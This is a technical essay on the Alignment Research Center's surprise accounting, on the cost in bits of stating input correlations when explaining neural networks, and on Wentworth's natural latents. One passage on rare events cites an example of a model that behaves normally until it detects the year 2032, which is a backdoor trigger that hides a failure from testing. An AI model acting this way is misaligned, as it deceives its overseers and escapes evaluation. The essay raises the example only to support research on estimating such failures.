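# The cost of stating input correlations when explaining neural networks, as models and data grow

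## Surprise accounting and the assumption of independence

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Its developers can measure how often it succeeds without learning why it succeeds or whether it will continue to when the inputs change. They would also need about a million runs to observe a failure that occurs once in a million. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to work out what computation the weights perform. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping AI systems in line with human intent, pursues a mathematical version of that project. It wants explanations in a formal language from which an algorithm can deduce how the network will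 behave, even if no person can understand them.

Any such explanation needs a default assumption about whatever it leaves out, and ARC's default is that quantities are independent. That assumption is false for text and photographs. An explanation of a network that processes text therefore has to include at least some of the correlations between words, and each one makes the explanation longer. The added length, and how it grows with the size of networks and datasets, directly affects whether ARC's project can work for real systems.

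### The default and its failures

Suppose someone knows the average of a quantity X and the average of a quantity Y, and needs the average of their product. The two averages alone do not settle it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose to guess anyway:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

The guess stands until somebody points out a relation between X and Y, and then it changes. This is the presumption of independence.

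Their main illustration, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Among the integers up to a large N, about one in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. This estimate needs correcting, because when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Considering divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring integers is even. Nothing in the initial estimate reveals this error, since its probabilities account for bad luck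 but not for the chance that someone has overlooked a relation.

When we find a relation between quantities, Tao's second rule is to treat them as independent after accounting for whatever causes the correlation. Much of the later argument about natural data depends on how often such a cause exists.

The same failure occurs in small logical circuits. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The circuit's last gate is an XOR, which takes the outputs of two AND gates and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Assuming that every gate's inputs are independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the XOR outputs 1 with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 2/8, because the AND gates share an input and so tend to output the same value. An algorithm that also tracked the correlation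 between the two AND gates would do better, but it would have to be told which pair to track, and a large circuit has a great many pairs.

### Why ARC does not ask for proofs

A proof would remove the guesswork. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on an algorithmic task and then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Jacob Hilton of ARC discussed the lessons in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest relies only on the fact that accuracy cannot fall below 0%. Proofs of intermediate length that exploit the network's structure get a better bound for their length, which supports the idea that a short proof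 reflects real understanding. But the bounds get weaker as the proofs get shorter, because a proof must allow for the worst that any interaction between parts of the network could do, including interactions that have no bearing on the behaviour in question.

Hilton gives an example from image networks in which an earlier and a later neuron both detect curves, and the weights between them suggest that the earlier one drives the later one. Proving this would require ruling out that another neuron cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers instead assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds one. It is usually very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that the digit 0 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though hardly anybody doubts it.

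ARC therefore settles for a heuristic explanation, which is a best estimate that takes account of whatever structure someone has pointed out, assumes no further structure, and can be revised. For the small transformer, ARC's heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from the proofs did. ARC regards proofs as unworkable for large networks.

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. For example, if A, B and C are unknowns that each equal +1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate has moved away from it. Someone choosing arguments to mislead can cause much larger errors, for instance by working out all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano,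 Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses that case and concludes that heuristic arguments may need a measure of quality. The candidate it mentions is surprise accounting, which would favour short arguments that explain a quantity over long ones that merely calculate it, though an estimator could still be wrong when given misleading arguments.

### Total surprise

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one head from a fair coin carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. Surprise accounting scores an explanation by a sum:

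total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the explanation's free parameters, meaning the choices it had to get right for no apparent reason. The second measures how improbable the behaviour is to someone who already has the explanation. The two terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so one can add them. A lower total means a better explanation.

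The rule also applies to a network that has memorised a list of facts. A lookup table adds a lot to the total surprise because it states every entry separately. If the network in fact generalises from some pattern, an explanation that uses the pattern may have a lower total. If no explanation has a lower total, the table is good enough by this standard.

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, each with seven gates, and a final gate joins the two halves. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 inputs. The Alignment Research Center compares four explanations of that fact.

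| What the explanation states | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The final OR and the pattern of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so seeing that they are all TRUE carries 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, which reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits. The total, including the bit for the explanation, falls by more than half, to about 107 bits.

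The next observation concerns the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate. In the eight pairs where the inputs first enter, exactly one of the two wires carries a NOT; in the seven later pairs, the wires match. Stating this takes one bit per pair, or 15 bits. The paired signals at the entry layer are therefore exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. In the next layer, a gate and its counterpart may be of the same type or of different types, and nobody has yet noticed a pattern in this. If the types differ, the opposition survives, and if they match, it disappears. The correlation therefore halves on average at each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, and then −0.125 at the final OR gate. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time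 if the inputs are independent. The correlation lowers that probability to 0.25 × 0.875, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. Over 256 inputs, this reduces the surprise by 15.08 bits, slightly more than the 15 bits needed to state the observation.

Another seven bits specify that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and the reverse. By De Morgan's laws (the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B"), the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. The total is 23 bits. Hilton knows that no better explanation exists, barring a fluke, because he built the circuit by drawing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two with an OR.

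The 15 bits for the NOT gates barely helped when the explanation first included them, but without them the last seven bits could not have removed 91 bits of surprise. A search that accepted a new fact only if it removed clearly more bits of surprise than it took to state would have stopped at the OR gate. The same difficulty should arise with correlations among a network's inputs, since the usefulness of stating one can depend on which others the explanation already contains.

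### What the bits are relative to

Statisticians have long balanced the size of a model against its fit. The Alignment Research Center likens total surprise to the Bayesian information criterion, which has the same two parts. For a model with k free parameters and n observations, the criterion equals, up to a constant factor, (k/2)·log₂ n bits for the parameters plus log₂(1/L) bits for the data, where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Similarly, under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the model and then use it to describe the data.

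Hilton accepts that surprise accounting has the same motivation as methods such as minimum description length, but says the task is different. Those methods choose a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting scores explanations of what an existing model does. If the dataset is the 256 pairs of input and output, minimum description length selects a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This circuit summarizes the data very well but doesn't explain why the particular circuit being studied, with its fifteen gates and various NOTs, behaves the same way. The distinction seems to fade for a network's inputs, however, because the correlations in a body of text are facts about a dataset, and stating them in as few bits as possible is the problem that minimum description length addresses.

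The totals in the table depend on the choice of reference class, which Hilton concedes is somewhat arbitrary. He assumes a population of circuits in which each gate is an AND or an OR at random and each wire has a NOT or lacks one at random. The OR gate took one bit to specify because he considered only AND and OR. If all sixteen possible two-input gates had been equally likely, it would have taken four. He would like to allow other reference classes, and combinations of them, but considers the issue unresolved and an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. Christiano and colleagues had a related problem in their 2024 paper when they tried to judge estimators by their average error over a population of mathematical expressions. The choice of population seemed arbitrary, and they hoped eventually to do without one.

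So a figure in bits for an explanation of a real network would mean little by itself. A claim about how that figure grows as networks and datasets get bigger is more reliable, as long as the reference class stays fixed.

### From random inputs to natural ones

All 256 inputs to Hilton's circuit count equally, as if each of the eight input bits were set by a fair coin toss. Because the input bits are independent, every correlation in the example comes from the circuit's wiring, and describing the inputs adds nothing to the explanation's total surprise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept this convenient assumption. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) moves from surprise accounting to mechanistic estimators, which are algorithms that deduce a network's average output from its structure, but its central conjecture is again about uniformly random strings of bits.

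Neighbouring letters in written English are strongly correlated. Roughly one letter in a thousand is a q, and three in a hundred are a u. If neighbouring letters were independent, "qu" would make up about three in every 100,000 pairs of letters. In fact a u follows nearly every q, so the pair is about thirty times as common. If a network contains a unit that switches on at "qu", the independent estimate, which treats the input variables as unrelated, puts the unit's activity too low by the same factor, and this error carries into every later calculation that depends on the unit.

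To correct the estimate, the explanation has to state that u follows q. This takes few bits, and in a long text the saving recurs often enough to make up for them. But spelling, grammar, stock phrases, names and facts about the world also make some English sentences more likely than others. The bits that an explanation uses to state such correlations are its naming cost. ARC has not yet dealt with these correlations. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's executive director, lists extending ARC's methods to models that learned from real-world data among its most ambitious goals. This requires separating what a model has learned about its environment from how its computational machinery works.

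Nobody appears to have measured how many bits it takes to state the input correlations needed to explain a trained network on natural inputs. There are three possible answers to how this number scales, and the arguments about it rely on related results.

Stating the input correlations may take few bits. Most correlations in natural data might come from a modest number of hidden causes, such as a document's topic or the direction of the light in a photograph. An explanation could then state those causes and treat everything else as independent, as Tao's second rule recommends. It could stop growing even as the data kept growing.

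The number of bits an explanation needs to state the regularities in the data may keep growing, but more slowly than the data. A network's weights can store only so many regularities, and the explanation needs only the ones the network uses. The size of the network would then limit the number of bits, however much text there was.

The description of the input correlations may instead approach the size of the network and the dataset if natural data consists largely of separate facts, most of them rare, that do not follow from one another or from any common cause. Each fact would then need its own entry, and the shortest explanation would be close to a lookup table.

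## When naming a correlation pays for itself

An explanation states a correlation once but can use it on every input. Let c be the number of bits it takes to state the correlation, s the surprise in bits that it removes per input on average, and N the number of inputs whose outputs the explanation has to account for. Stating the correlation lowers the total surprise when

N · s > c

The most important quantity for naming cost is N, the number of inputs. Naming the same correlation can waste bits over a hundred inputs and save thousands over a million, so the naming cost of the best explanation depends on how many correlations save more bits than they take to name as N rises.

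### Two bits among a thousand

Suppose a network reads 1,000 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one of its units fires when two particular bits are both 1. Those two bits agree 90% of the time, and both are 1 in half of those cases, so the unit fires on 45% of inputs. If the two bits were independent, it would fire on 25%. As in Hilton's circuit, the explanation predicts outputs from the distribution of inputs, without access to the individual inputs.

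With the independent estimate, the average surprise per input is 0.45 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.55 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 1.128 bits. With the correct rate it is 0.993 bits. The correlation therefore saves about 0.135 bits per input.

The explanation has to specify which two bits are correlated and how strongly. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so specifying one takes log₂ 499,500 ≈ 18.9 bits. Specifying the strength takes about ½ log₂ N bits, where N is the number of inputs. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that stating a frequency to the nearest 1/N would take about log₂ N bits, but steps of about 1/√N are fine enough, and there are only about √N of them. At N = 167, the strength takes 3.7 bits and the whole statement takes 22.6, which equals the number of bits saved by naming the correlation. Naming it therefore breaks even at about the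 167th input.

If the two bits agree only 51% of the time, the unit fires on 25.5% of inputs. The saving drops to about 0.000096 bits per input, and the break-even point rises to about 292,500 inputs. For weak correlations, the saving is proportional to the square of the agreement above 50%, so halving that excess roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed to break even.

*Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions* (Santhanam and Wainwright, 2009) gives a similar rule for the number of samples needed to work out which pairs among p binary variables are directly linked. When the weakest link has a small strength λ, every method needs a number of samples at least proportional to log p / λ². As in the break-even calculation, the logarithm comes from the number of candidates, and the square comes from how little information each sample gives about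 a weak link.

Most of the 22.6 bits specify which pair is correlated, and an explanation that left them out would accept chance correlations. In any sample, some of half a million unrelated pairs will agree noticeably more than half the time. The tutorial shows that a code chosen before seeing the data has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of shortening random data by more than k bits. The same bound applies to an explanation that counts all the bits needed to select its pair. In *High-dimensional Ising model selection with Bayesian information criteria*, Barber and Drton (2014) make a similar correction to the Bayesian information criterion, which tends to select too many variables when there are many to choose from. They count roughly p²ᵏ ways to place k links among p variables, which implies a penalty of about 2 log p per link.

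The number of bits to add for stating a correlation is partly a convention. *GraphInfer* (Labouriau, 2026) describes a statistics package that infers which variables in a dataset are linked. By default, its corrected criterion adds log p per link, where p is the number of variables, or about 10 bits for 1,000 variables. With that penalty, stating the two-bit correlation would save as many bits as it adds after 98 inputs instead of 167.

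An explanation might avoid stating the strength of a correlation by learning it from the inputs as they arrive. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind, prequential coding, in which a model trained on the earlier data predicts each new block and no parameters are transmitted. In exchange, the early blocks take extra bits to encode, because the model has had little data to learn from.

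A shorter option is to ignore the inputs and state that the unit fires 45% of the time. For a single unit, this takes ½ log₂ N bits and saves more bits than it uses after about 15 inputs. Strictly by the rule, it is the better explanation, although it doesn't explain why the unit fires so often. Naming the correlation is better when many units depend on the same pair, because one statement then corrects all of them. At 167 inputs, it becomes better once seven units need correcting.

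### Total correlation

The total correlation of a set of variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, where entropy is average surprise. It measures how many extra bits per input are needed to describe the variables as if they were independent. Two fair bits each have an entropy of 1 bit. If they agree 90% of the time, their joint entropy is 1.469 bits, so their total correlation is 0.531 bits.

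The unit in the example recovers only 0.135 of those bits because its output does not distinguish the three cases in which it is silent. A network that passed both bits through to its output would recover all 0.531, and stating the correlation would then break even after 41 inputs. No network can recover more, because assuming independent inputs cannot put the estimate of a network's outputs further from the truth, in bits per input, than it puts the description of the inputs themselves. The total correlation therefore caps the saving from all the input correlations together.

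Total correlation does not measure how many bits it takes to state the correlations. If all 1,000 bits of an input are copies of one another, their total correlation is 999 bits per input, the highest possible for 1,000 fair bits, and an explanation can state the whole pattern in a few bits. If instead the 1,000 bits form 500 pairs, matched at random, and each pair agrees 90% of the time, the total correlation is only about 265 bits per input, but stating which bit goes with which takes about 4,260 bits. Measuring total correlation in natural data would therefore not settle on its own whether the correlations can be stated in few bits.

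### How the list grows

Suppose someone ranks all the correlations in a dataset by how much they save, and the k-th saves s₁ · k^(−a) bits per input, where s₁ is the saving from the strongest. If each costs about c bits to state, the k-th is worth naming when

N · s₁ · k^(−a) > c, which means k < (N · s₁ / c)^(1/a)

The number of correlations worth naming therefore grows as N^(1/a). If the list of correlations never ends, a must be greater than 1, because otherwise the savings would add up to infinitely many bits per input, and the total correlation is finite. So under this assumption the number worth naming always grows more slowly than the data, though perhaps only slightly. With a = 2, a hundred times as much data makes ten times as many correlations worth naming. With a = 1.1, it makes about 66 times as many. (Stating each correlation's strength also takes slightly more bits as N grows,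 which lowers these multiples. With the two-bit example's figures, going from one million inputs to 100 million gives about 9.5 and 60.) If the list is finite, growth stops once even the weakest correlation is worth naming.

The exponent a also determines how much structure the best explanation leaves out. Naming K correlations takes about c · K bits, and omitting the weaker ones leaves about c · K / (a − 1) bits of surprise over the N inputs. The two amounts are equal at a = 2, but at a = 1.1 the second is ten times the first. A short list of correlations can therefore mean that the data has little structure, or that most of its structure consists of correlations too weak to be worth stating individually.

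The power law here is an illustrative assumption, separate from measured growth exponents for natural data, but theories of how networks improve with scale use similar mathematics. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) conjectures that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces called quanta, that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that frequency of use follows a power law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) restates the argument with an explicit threshold τ, the minimum number of training tokens (words or word fragments) that must use a quantum for a network to learn it. If the k-th quantum's frequency falls as k^(−(α+1)), a network can learn about (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) quanta from D tokens. This has the same form as the growth law above, with a = α + 1, but it counts what a network learns rather than what an explanation should state.

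*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the exponent a from percolation, a model in which neighbouring points join at random into clusters. At the critical density, where clusters of every size appear, the benefit from learning the k-th largest cluster falls as k^(−(α+1)), and α = 1 in six or more dimensions. That gives a = 2, so a hundredfold increase in data lengthens the list tenfold. This value depends on a random process being exactly at its critical point, so it is weak evidence about English text.

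A more serious weakness is that the growth law adds up the savings from each correlation as if they didn't overlap. If three bits are always equal, each of the three pairs shares 1 bit of information, which suggests a saving of 3 bits. But the total correlation is only 2 bits, because any two of the equalities imply the third. Santhanam and Wainwright use nearly the same case to show that very strong links are hard to identify. When three variables are almost always equal, no reasonable amount of data is enough to tell which two of the three possible links are real.

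Labouriau sets out when the contributions of separate links add exactly. In a forest, meaning a set of links with no closed loops, each link's contribution to describing the data does not depend on the others. This makes the best forest easy to find by taking links in order of how much they save and skipping any that would close a loop. A forest on 1,000 variables has at most 999 of the 499,500 possible links, so when contributions add exactly, the list of links for a fixed set of inputs is finite and fairly short.

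Once loops are allowed, the value of a link depends on which others are present. A search that adds or removes one link at a time can stop at a set that no single change improves, even though better sets exist. Labouriau's more thorough search does not guarantee the best set either. The NOT gates in Hilton's circuit caused the same difficulty. Overlap between correlations makes the list shorter than the growth law predicts, but correlations useful only in combination, including those that involve three or more variables, can make it longer.

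### What it takes to describe a thousand variables

An explanation can describe all the correlations in a fixed format instead of selecting individual ones. These formats differ greatly in how many numbers they require. The last column of the table counts ½ log₂ N bits per number, which is about 10 bits when N is one million.

| What the explanation states about 1,000 variables | Numbers needed | Bits at one million inputs |
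|---|---|---|
| The average of each variable | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten latent variables and how each input depends on them | about 11,000 | 110,000 |
| The full covariance matrix | 500,500 | 5 million |
| A number for every triple of variables | 166,167,000 | 1.7 billion |
| The full joint distribution, if the variables are binary | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰² |

A covariance matrix for 1,000 inputs records how much each input varies and how each pair varies together, which takes 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 numbers. A latent variable is a hidden cause, such as a document's topic. If each input is a weighted sum of ten latent variables plus its own noise, the explanation needs 10,000 weights and 1,000 noise levels, about a forty-fifth as many numbers. If the latent variables capture the same correlations, they reduce surprise by the same amount, so far less data is needed before that reduction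 outweighs the length they add to the explanation.

Because total correlation is capped, the larger formats need a minimum amount of data before they save bits overall. With 1,000 fair bits, describing their correlations can save at most 999 bits per input. A complete table of pairs therefore cannot save more bits than it takes to state before about 2,900 inputs, and a complete table of triples cannot do so before about 1.7 million. These figures assume the most favourable data possible. Real data has a lower total correlation, so it would need more inputs.

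Identifying a single pair takes 18.9 bits. An explanation that lists many of the pairs, but not all, can instead give a yes or no for each possible pair, which takes 499,500 bits in total however many pairs it includes. Once the list is long enough for this to save bits, each additional pair adds little more than the bits for its strength.

No dataset could justify stating the full joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of 1,000 bits. GraphInfer counts only the combinations that occur in the data, since the probabilities of the others can't be estimated from it. With 1,000 varied bits, almost every input is a combination that appears only once, so the table becomes a lookup table with about as many entries as the dataset has inputs.

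### What the explanation is for

The break-even rule finds the explanation with the lowest total surprise. A much shorter explanation is enough to beat the independent estimate. In the two-bit example, a single statement of about 23 bits does so at 167 inputs. The explanation never has to get much longer, because a correlation that saves more bits than it takes to state on a small dataset also does so on a larger one. An experiment in which a few named correlations improve on the independent estimate is therefore weak evidence that the number of bits needed to name correlations stays low. The improvement could come from the strongest few correlations on a very long list.

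Predicting rare events is much more demanding. ARC wants to infer how often a network will behave in rare but unacceptable ways. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that a failure too rare to find by sampling can become much more common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Average surprise gives almost no weight to such cases. Suppose that two inputs are each active about once in 32,000 cases, and that a dangerous behaviour occurs when both are active. If the inputs were independent, this would happen about once in a billion cases, but they are correlated and it happens once in a million. Correcting this thousandfold error saves only about 0.0000085 bits per case. If stating the correlation takes as many bits as before, doing so saves bits overall only when the dataset has more than about 3.5 million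 cases. For any smaller dataset, the explanation with the lowest total surprise leaves the correlation out and underestimates how often the dangerous behaviour occurs.

One possible remedy is to look first for the best explanation of the network's average performance, then extend it using a different objective that gives more weight to rare cases. The extension would have to name correlations that are never worth naming for average performance, so its naming cost could be much higher than the break-even rule implies. An estimate of naming cost for one of these purposes does not apply to the others.

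All of these calculations assume a value for N. In its circuit example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) added up the surprise over all 256 possible inputs. For a network that reads 1,000 bits, the same convention would make N equal to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and almost any correlation, however weak, would be worth naming. N could instead be the size of the training set, the number of sampled inputs used to check the explanation, or the number of inputs the network will meet in use. For text, N also depends on whether an input is a token or a whole document. ARC notes that real-world distributions are often defined only implicitly, through a large number of points. The number of points is then a natural choice for N, but this does not settle how many points to use. Raising N from a million to a trillion multiplies the number of correlations worth naming by 1,000 if a = 2, and by about 285,000 if a = 1.1.

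## The view that a few hidden variables keep the cost small

If an explanation can state what causes correlations, it does not have to list them one at a time. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has argued since 2021 that the physical world usually makes this possible. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposed that for most systems, the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure cover nearly everything a distant observer could use. The natural abstraction hypothesis combines this claim with two others, that these small summaries are the concepts people use and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same ones.

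Wentworth's case is partly empirical. In slides for a talk, he argues that small summaries must exist fairly often, or science could not work the way it does. In *Natural Latents* (2025), he and his collaborator David Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they heard the word.

### What survives at a distance

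Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, compares the world to the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the version after n whispers Mₙ. Each player hears only the previous player, so the information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can shrink or stay level but never grow. It cannot fall below zero either, so it approaches some limit, and close to that limit each whisper loses almost nothing. Wentworth proves that two successive versions carry exactly the same information about the original only when a function of one always equals a function of the other, and that function carries all of the information:

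f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

He calls this a deterministic constraint. For example, the players might garble every word and still preserve the length of the message. In a box of gas, collisions soon erase how each molecule was moving, but the total energy and the number of molecules stay the same.

The equality only has to hold in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, throws the original away, and repeats this with each copy. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². No single string preserves the original length, but the average length tends to change less at each stage. The stages add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average, for a total of σ². So however long the process runs, the average estimates the original length at least as well as one direct measurement with error variance σ².

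If distant parts of a document or photograph affect each other only through long chains of intermediate steps, an explanation could state the few quantities that persist through those chains and otherwise treat distant parts as independent. The theorem covers only what persists over long distances, so this would not help with correlations between neighbours, such as a q and the u beside it, which make up much of the correlation in text.

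Even at long distances, the theorem does not limit how many quantities survive. Wentworth once called the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, objected that the theorems do not address dimension, which is the whole point of the claim. Wentworth agreed in his reply. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints imply low dimension, which he conceded is arguably not true in general.

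They also objected that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while useful concepts apply at moderate distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too, and said that extending the results to finite distances had turned out harder than he expected. A commenter on his original post noted that the theorem concerns predictions about a single source, M₀. Predictions about many different things could each require a different summary, and the length of the description needed to name the summaries would then depend on how many there are.

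### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's later work drops the chain of messages and starts from observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent variable Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions, each to within an error measured in bits.

The first is mediation, which means that the observed variables are independent once Λ is known:

ε_med ≥ D_KL( P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · ∏ P[Xᵢ | Λ] )

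D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data using the wrong distribution. Here it equals the total correlation left among the variables once Λ is known. An error of zero means that Λ accounts for all the correlation among them.

The second is redundancy, which means that each observed variable is enough on its own to determine Λ:

ε_red ≥ H(Λ | Xᵢ) for every i

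H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xᵢ. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant across the patches. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, observing one portion gives almost no further information about another far away.

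Their main theorem is that, for two observed variables, if Λ satisfies mediation and another latent variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. This is because any information shared by both observed variables must come through Λ, their only connection. Every mediator therefore contains the information in a natural latent, which makes the natural latent the smallest mediator.

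Mediation is the condition that matters for naming cost, because it lets an explanation treat everything else as independent. Redundancy makes the latent variable essentially unique, so different observers will agree on it. An example from *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by the same authors, shows the difference. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because two flips are too few to reveal the bias. Yet the bias still explains why the flips are correlated, and an explanation could use it. So the absence of a natural latent is weaker evidence of a high naming cost than it might seem.

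### A thousand flips of one coin

Suppose each input to a network records 1,000 flips of a coin, with a new coin for each input. The coin's probability of heads, Λ, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Across inputs, a single flip comes up heads half the time. Two flips in the same input both come up heads with probability E[Λ²] = 1/3, whereas independence would give 1/4. Their covariance is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The variance of one flip is 1/4, so each of the 499,500 pairs of flips has a correlation of 1/3.

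Once Λ is known, the flips are independent, so ε_med is zero and one latent variable accounts for every correlation. An explanation only has to state that all the flips in an input share a bias and that the bias is uniformly distributed. It can average over Λ, so it doesn't have to give the bias of any particular coin. This short statement can save up to 274 bits per input. That is the total correlation of the flips, the difference between the sum of their separate entropies (1,000 bits) and their joint entropy (about 726 bits).

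Stating that every pair of flips has a correlation of 1/3 would also be short, but it would not determine how larger groups behave. With a shared bias Λ, the probability that ten particular flips all come up heads is E[Λ¹⁰] = 1/11. Assuming independence gives 1/1,024, which is about 93 times too low. Including the latent variable corrects this error without any further statement.

Redundancy is harder to satisfy, because a single flip provides little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell use two batches of 1,000 flips from the same coin and take the median of each, which is the side that came up more often. The medians match unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, so by the theorem the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits. For more than two observed variables,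 the error bound grows with their number, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping many small variables into a few large ones.

Grouping tightens the bound but covers less of the correlation. In the 1,000-flip example, the first 500 flips and the last 500 share about 3.4 bits of information. The other 271 bits of total correlation lie within the two halves, and the same bias explains those too. In a document, by contrast, the subject and the author might account for most of the information the two halves share, but they would not account for the spelling and grammar within each half.

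### From hidden variables to bits

Wentworth and Lorell study when people and AI systems with different concepts can understand each other. They don't mention surprise accounting, so any conclusion about naming cost is an inference from their work. The strongest version of that inference requires a fixed set of latent variables to account for nearly all the correlation in natural data. More data would then only add precision to the numbers that describe those variables. If the dataset grew a millionfold, from a million inputs to a trillion, the naming cost of the ten latent variables would only double, from about 110,000 bits to about 220,000.

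This conclusion doesn't follow even when an exact natural latent exists. A natural latent carries the least information about each input of any mediator, but the naming cost depends on how many bits it takes to describe how the inputs depend on the latent.

For example, suppose a network reads 1,000 fair bits, each of which either copies a hidden coin toss or reverses it. The pattern of copies and reversals is arbitrary but the same for every input. The hidden toss meets both conditions exactly and carries one bit, but it takes 999 bits to state which of the other bits match the first and which are its reverse. Stating the pattern is still worthwhile, because it saves 999 bits per input.

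Suppose instead that the network reads 50 image patches of 20 bits each, and an arbitrary rule sorts the roughly one million possible patches into two classes. All 50 patches in an input belong to the same class. The class is again an exact natural latent that carries one bit, but stating the rule takes about a million bits and saves at most 49 bits per input. Stating it would not shorten the total description until about the 21,400th input. Natural categories such as "dog" are surely less arbitrary than this, but the theorems do not limit how complicated they can be.

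Chan, Lang and Jenner make a related criticism that the results address how much information an abstraction contains but ignore how it is represented. Their example is a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to perform but infeasible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone trying to read it. Wentworth agreed that the results were missing an account of representation and said this had become his main subject of research.

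He had also hoped to show that the observed variables follow a simple type of distribution once the abstraction is known. An existing result, the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, gives conditions under which most variables in a sparsely connected system belong to the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and many other distributions that can be specified with few numbers. If the theorem applied to natural abstractions, the rest of the description would also have been short. The proof turned out to be wrong. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that in 2023, Wentworth put the chance that the statement itself was false at 80%.

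### Whether the latent variables exist and stay few

Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist, even approximately. An exact one exists only if the observed variables satisfy a deterministic constraint and are independent once its value is known. A mediator, however, always exists. With two variables, X₁ is one, because once X₁ is known, nothing about it remains uncertain. But naming X₁ as the cause of its own correlation with X₂ explains nothing, and the description of how X₂ depends on X₁ could be as long as a table of every combination of their values. Stating the correlations briefly therefore requires a mediator that takes few bits to describe.

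Mixed data is another difficulty. A June 2024 follow-up to *Natural Latents: The Math* states in its title that natural latents "are not robust to tiny mixtures". The title of an August follow-up gives a more favourable result, that a robust natural latent over a mixture is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. Natural text is a mixture of many kinds of document, so a variable that works for all of them together should also work for each kind. But a variable that works for recipes may fail once the data includes a few legal contracts.

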